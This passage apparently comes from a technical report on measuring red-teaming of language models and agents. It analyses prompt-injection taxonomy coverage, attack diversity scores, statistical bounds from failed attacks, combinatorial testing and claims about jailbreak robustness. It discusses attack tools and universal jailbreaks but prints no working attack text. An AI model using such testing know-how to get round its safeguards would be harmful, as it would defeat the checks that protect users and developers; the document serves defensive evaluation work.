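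In Anthropic's bounty on the filters whose first stage uses little compute, no attack got the model to answer all the queries in full detail. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools. A deeper search exposed this failure, which belongs in the first group because Anthropic had already tested for the danger at length.

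## What a coverage figure can and cannot prove

The meaning of a taxonomy coverage percentage depends on what the developer counted. A high one is not always good news, though readers tend to take it that way. Damianakis and Psounis write that AutoPI's full sweep covered 91 percent of PIAtlas's techniques, meaning that each of those techniques broke the target at least once. Iyer and colleagues write that three benchmarks cover 25 percent of their matrix, meaning that tests exist for a quarter of its cells, regardless of how a model performs on them. A developer that tried every technique on a perfectly robust model would report 0 percent by the first measure and 100 percent by the second.

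### How the denominator sets the percentage

Coverage of the second kind is a weighted average:

coverage = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *cᵢ* is 1 if a test exists for cell *i* and 0 if not, and *wᵢ* is the weight of the cell. Iyer and colleagues' 25 percent gives all 24 cells the same weight. Their alternative figure of about 80 percent weights each cell by its leaves, the separate types of attack in their taxonomy. Other choices are just as easy to make, and each row below describes the same three benchmarks.

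| What counts | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells, leaving out those with only a few methods | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Leaves in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Leaves in covered cells, leaving out those with only a few methods | 278 of 507 | 55% |
| Cells, without the column for attacks on model internals | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Attackers' targets with at least one test | 3 of 4 | 75% |

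Iyer and colleagues defend the first figure by arguing that weighting by leaves confuses how much researchers have studied a threat with how important it is. Service disruption has only 27 leaves because few people have studied it, and a company whose attackers run up its computing bill gains nothing from hundreds of tests of role-play. They also argue that the finding doesn't depend on how finely they divide the matrix, since splitting a row or column could only lower the percentage.

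The first argument is a good reason to distrust the 81 percent figure, but it doesn't show that the 25 percent figure is right. Equal weights are also a judgement about importance. They make stealing data through an image, a cell with no leaves, count as much as bypassing a model's safety training through conversation, which has 108 leaves. A company that only offers a hosted chatbot might reasonably give most attacks on model internals no weight.

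The second argument is wrong. Suppose someone splits the row for bypassing safety training into two kinds of harm, and HarmBench tests both with all four of its kinds of attack. Coverage then rises to 10 of 30 cells, or 33 percent. Splitting the service disruption row instead, into the three subcategories that Iyer and colleagues themselves describe, lowers coverage to 6 of 36 cells, or 17 percent. Both splits are defensible, and neither changes which tests are run.

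None of the benchmarks tests service disruption, so that category stays empty whether it has one row or ten in the taxonomy. The coverage percentage changes with the number of rows, so a list of untested categories is more informative.

The problem remains even with finer units. Sixty of the 507 leaves are catch-alls that each hold ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest, for small changes to images, holds 126. A tester who tried just one of those 126 techniques could count the leaf as covered.

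Damianakis and Psounis's coverage measure also depends on which level of the taxonomy is counted. The single template that comes with AgentDojo covers three of PIAtlas's six classes (50 percent), five of its 34 techniques (15 percent) and five of its 132 sub-techniques (4 percent).

### Scoring a method with its own taxonomy

A tool that writes an attack for every entry in a taxonomy will tend to score well when coverage is measured by counting the entries it covers. AutoPI has this advantage over its rivals. Comparing the tools at equal numbers of successful attacks reduces its lead, but the measure is still circular because the same taxonomy is used to write AutoPI's attacks and to score their coverage.

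Damianakis and Psounis therefore also ran a check that doesn't use the taxonomy. They replaced the attacker's goal in each successful injection with a placeholder and used a language model to turn the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Texts with similar content get similar vectors. For a sample of *k* injections, they then calculated the Vendi score:

VS = exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*)

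where the *λᵢ* are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the vectors, divided by *k*. The score works as an effective number of different texts. It is 1 if all the injections are identical and *k* if they have nothing in common.

In samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's full sweep and PIMiner both scored 9.7. When a second model produced the vectors, PIMiner came first with 13.9 and the full sweep scored at most 11.8. But the full sweep led with both models on the scenarios that AgentDojo's template doesn't break. With the first model, it scored 14.9 there in samples of 132, against 10.1 for PIMiner.

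The sweep's own lines are therefore varied, but AutoPI's output as a whole is no more varied than PIMiner's by this measure, because the template makes up about a quarter of it. The second model is probably the more independent check, because Damianakis and Psounis told the first to represent a text's rhetorical strategy, which is close to what PIAtlas classifies, and gave the second no such instruction. Neither model is neutral, though, since an attacker can change a text's vector with superficial edits that don't change the technique.

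A bigger limitation is that no score on PIAtlas can reflect what PIAtlas leaves out. A test could cover everything in PIAtlas and might still never vary two of the properties in *The Devil is in the Context*: whether the user can see the injection and whether it changes the agent's memory. Rawat and colleagues made the same point in 2024 about Rainbow Teaming, which searches a matrix and can only use the attack styles and harm categories already in it.

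### What an empty or a covered cell means

The rule of thumb that limits a judge's error rate to about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error also applies to an attack that fails in *n* independent tries. The exact 95 percent limit, which differs noticeably when *n* is small, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At any higher rate, a run of *n* failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

| Tries without a success | Success rate could still be as high as |
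|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five failed attacks in a cell are weak evidence that the target resists attacks of that kind. If a grid has 100 cells and every attack has a 10 percent chance of success, five tries per cell will leave about 59 cells with no successes, and the tester will report about 41 percent coverage. Against the same target, coverage will be about 88 percent with 20 tries per cell and over 99 percent with 50.

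Even a 3 percent average success rate may matter, particularly if the attack always works on three queries in a hundred and never on the rest. An attacker who wanted an answer to one of those three would succeed every time.

The limits also assume that the tries are independent and that the tester wants to know about further tries of the same kind. Sending one text five times to a model that always chooses its most likely next word counts as one try. A hundred failures by a poor attacker are little evidence of how a good one would do. For example, three techniques worked only for AutoPI's rivals.

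AutoPI's results show that a blank, a sub-technique with no recorded success, can be hard to interpret. The full sweep left 54 of the 132 sub-techniques blank. Roughly 540 scenarios never broke, and each received up to four lines per sub-technique, so most of the blank sub-techniques failed about 2,000 times each. But all those failures come from scenarios that resisted every other attack too. The sweep stops testing a scenario at the first success, so a late sub-technique could be blank even if it would have worked on up to 230 scenarios that the template or an earlier line had already broken.

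A covered cell needs the same caution. One success in five tries is compatible with a true success rate from 0.5 to 72 percent, and one in a hundred with a rate from 0.03 to 5.4 percent. A cell may also be covered only because of a scoring error, since false successes fill cells just as they inflate union coverage.

On a resistant target, the coverage figure can depend on a couple of results. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AgentDojo's template alone covers three of the six classes and AutoPI's full sweep covers five, a difference of two injections. AutoDojo succeeded four times against the same model but covered none of the 132 sub-techniques. All four successes used the same text, which stated the attacker's goal as a plain command, and the three labellers couldn't agree on which kind of plain command it was.

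### Why testers can't try every combination

The AutoPI experiments used one sub-technique per line, but real attacks usually combine several. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the median template in public collections uses three techniques from two classes. The number of combinations grows quickly, and a full test would have to run each one on all 949 AgentDojo scenarios.

| Sub-techniques per injection | Combinations | Runs on 949 scenarios |
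|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 125,268 |
| 2 | 8,646 | 8.2 million |
| 3 | 374,660 | 356 million |
| 6 | 6.5 billion | 6.2 trillion |

AutoPI takes about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per run on the mid-sized open model, so testing all the pairs would take nearly 1,400 GPU-hours, which a large developer could manage. The triples would take about 59,000 GPU-hours, and the sets of six would take more than 100,000 GPU-years. These totals assume only one wording per combination and no variation in where the attacker puts the text.

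Software engineers have long had the same difficulty. A program with 20 on-off settings has more than a million configurations, and nobody tests them all. In pairwise testing, engineers run only enough tests to try every combination of values for each pair of settings, which is 100 percent pairwise coverage. Six well-chosen tests could reach that coverage for the nine properties in *The Devil is in the Context*, while testing every combination of all nine would take 512.

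This works because of how most software fails. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a failure that occurred when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Any test with both settings triggers the failure, whatever the other settings are, so a tester who tries every pair of settings will find it.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) generalized this in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, arguing that if combinations of *n* or fewer settings trigger every fault in a system, then testing all combinations of *n* settings is effectively as good as testing everything. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, studied failure records, including 15 years of medical device recalls, to find out how large *n* has to be.

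Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) report that one or two settings cause most software failures and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more, a pattern they call the interaction rule. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives six as the most settings involved in any failure across thousands of reports. Testing only pairs of settings can therefore miss faults. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which pairwise testing could have identified between 50 and 97 percent of faults, and NIST's *Automated Combinatorial Testing for Software* notes that some errors appear only when three, four or more settings interact. NIST offers a tool that generates tests for combinations of up to six settings, which it considers practical for most applications.

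### Whether the argument carries over to language models

The 2004 argument has conditions that language models don't meet well. Kuhn and colleagues limit it to settings with a small number of distinct values. Flow volume can be sorted into a few ranges, but a claim of authority can be worded in any number of ways, and a model may accept one wording and refuse the next. They also require that the software's behaviour not depend on complex sequences of events, but it does in long conversations and in agents that use several tools.

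The device in Kuhn's example also fails every time the two settings coincide, so one test of that combination is enough to find the fault. But if a pair of techniques works on a language model 20 percent of the time, a tester needs 14 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once.

Pairwise testing also saves fewer tests for injections than for programs, where each test sets every parameter at once and so covers many pairs. In principle, one injection could use all 132 sub-techniques and so contain all 8,646 pairs, but nobody could write it sensibly. An injection with three sub-techniques contains only three pairs, so a tester would need at least 2,882 injections per scenario. A failed injection also wouldn't show that every pair in it was ineffective. Two techniques might work well together while the third causes the model to detect the attack, whereas an extra setting doesn't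 stop Kuhn's device from failing.

There is only a little evidence on the most important question, whether language models obey anything like the interaction rule. The successful injections in AutoPI's basic sweep have a median length of 31 words and show about two sub-techniques each. That suggests one or two techniques are often enough, as the rule would predict. But the sweep broke only a quarter of the scenarios on a fairly weak target. Climbing the Hill broke far more, with injections of 219 words that typically combine five or six sub-techniques. Researchers could find out how many of those were necessary by removing one technique at a time from successful injections and rerunning them, which would be the equivalent of NIST's work on failure records.

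Another difference is that the device recalls came from ordinary use, where rare combinations of settings seldom occur, whereas an attacker can look for them on purpose. NIST nevertheless describes combinatorial testing as especially effective for secure software. It is also a sensible way to choose tests for a language model, and it would have exposed the missing combinations in the prompt-injection benchmarks. But even 100 percent pairwise coverage would be far from exhaustive.

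### Coverage and the number of failures found

Programmers also measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Inozemtseva and Holmes found in 2014 that coverage correlates only weakly with the tests' ability to detect faults when the number of tests is held constant. Larger sets of tests both cover more code and find more faults, which makes coverage look more useful than it is.

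Comparisons of attack taxonomy coverage should use test sets of the same size. A developer who doubles the number of tests while filling in empty cells can't tell whether the extra failures came from the added tests or the broader coverage. Even then, higher coverage needn't mean more broken scenarios. AutoPI's full sweep covered more techniques than the rewritten template but broke fewer scenarios.

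Some researchers look for a better denominator inside the model. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, 2024) measured neuron coverage, meaning which neurons a prompt activates, and found significant differences between normal and jailbreak queries. Zhou suggests using neuron coverage to decide which tests to run first and which to drop as redundant. *RACC* (2026) defines six coverage criteria based on patterns of activity that represent safety-related concepts, because individual neurons are numerous and redundant.

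These measures avoid some of the arbitrariness of a hand-made taxonomy, and a tester can't raise them just by relabelling attacks. But they require access to the model's internals, and a measure that separates jailbreaks from normal queries won't necessarily identify the better of two sets of jailbreaks. To test whether it can, researchers would have to repeat Inozemtseva and Holmes's comparison, using equally large sets of attacks and counting the weaknesses each set finds.

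### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Testers can use the failures they have found to estimate how much they are missing. Good–Turing estimation, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only two numbers. If a tester has *n* successes, and *f₁* of them show a technique that appears in no other success, then

chance that the next success shows a new technique ≈ *f₁* / *n*

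If we set aside one of the *n* successes at random and treat it as the next to occur, it will look new when none of the others shares its technique. That is true for *f₁* of the *n* successes.

AutoPI's basic sweep had about 230 successes against Qwen3.6-35B. Suppose ten of them each used a technique seen in no other success. The estimate would then be 10/230, or about 4 percent. If every technique had appeared dozens of times, the estimate would be zero, and the tester could reasonably stop looking for new techniques with that method.

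The 4 percent is a share of future successes. The tester can't work out from it how many techniques are missing, because one moderately rare technique and a hundred very rare ones could give the same figure. The figure also depends on the labels. If the taxonomy has no entry for a new kind of attack, the labeller will either leave it out or put it under an existing heading, and the estimate won't reflect it. The same happens when a new kind of attack is put in a catch-all category.

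More seriously, the method assumes that the next successful attack will come from the same source as the earlier ones. That is reasonable for a tester who keeps running the same tool, but an attacker can attack in a different way.

Climbing the Hill's results show how wrong the estimate can be. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 788 of its successes and found 21 techniques. At most 21 successes can contain a technique that appears in no other success, so the estimate can't exceed 21/788, or 2.7 percent. That may well be right for Climbing the Hill's next success, but AutoPI's full sweep, on the same model and scenarios, succeeded with at least ten techniques that appeared in none of those 788.

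A developer can use Good–Turing to tell when one search has stopped finding new kinds of attack, but not to estimate the chance that the next real attack will be of a new kind. The problem is even worse if the attacker has read the developer's results, because those results show which techniques to avoid.

### What a defensible claim states

*The Devil is in the Context* recommends that developers of defences state which categories of attack they evaluated, which they claim to stop, and which combinations are out of scope. It also recommends that benchmark designers list what they left out on purpose and what they couldn't determine. Damianakis and Psounis want developers to report coverage and results for each class alongside the success rate under adaptive attack. Readers also need a few numbers to judge an empty cell.

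The taxonomy's version matters because the denominator of the coverage figure changes with it. PIAtlas's published list has 131 sub-techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis added one for a technique that had no sub-techniques. New attacks also keep appearing. In Iyer and colleagues' collection, papers from the first half of 2026 mentioned 1,752 attacks and presented 357 of them as new.

The attacker's budget should include any training before the test as well as the number of attempts. A test can also leave out attempts by accident. On IPI Arena, AutoPI's generator declined some goals, so an unbroken scenario received 378 attempts on average instead of the planned 529.

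An invented claim that includes all of this might look as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Version 2, with 132 sub-techniques of equal weight |
| Attempts per cell | One new line on each of 100 randomly chosen queries |
| Attacker | An untrained open model that knows the user's task and gets no feedback; 13,000 runs in total |
| Judge | Catches 85 percent of real successes; people confirmed every reported success |
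| Exclusions | Images, combined techniques, attacks over several messages, and two sub-techniques that the generator refused to write |
| Result | 10 sub-techniques succeeded at least once and 120 never did |

With these details, a reader can calculate how high the success rate could still be in the 120 empty cells. For any one cell, 100 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 3 percent, or 3.5 percent after correcting for successes that the judge misses. A limit that holds for all 120 cells at once is higher, about 9 percent, because some cells will stay empty by luck. With five queries per cell instead of 100, the result could have looked the same, but this limit would have been about 93 percent.
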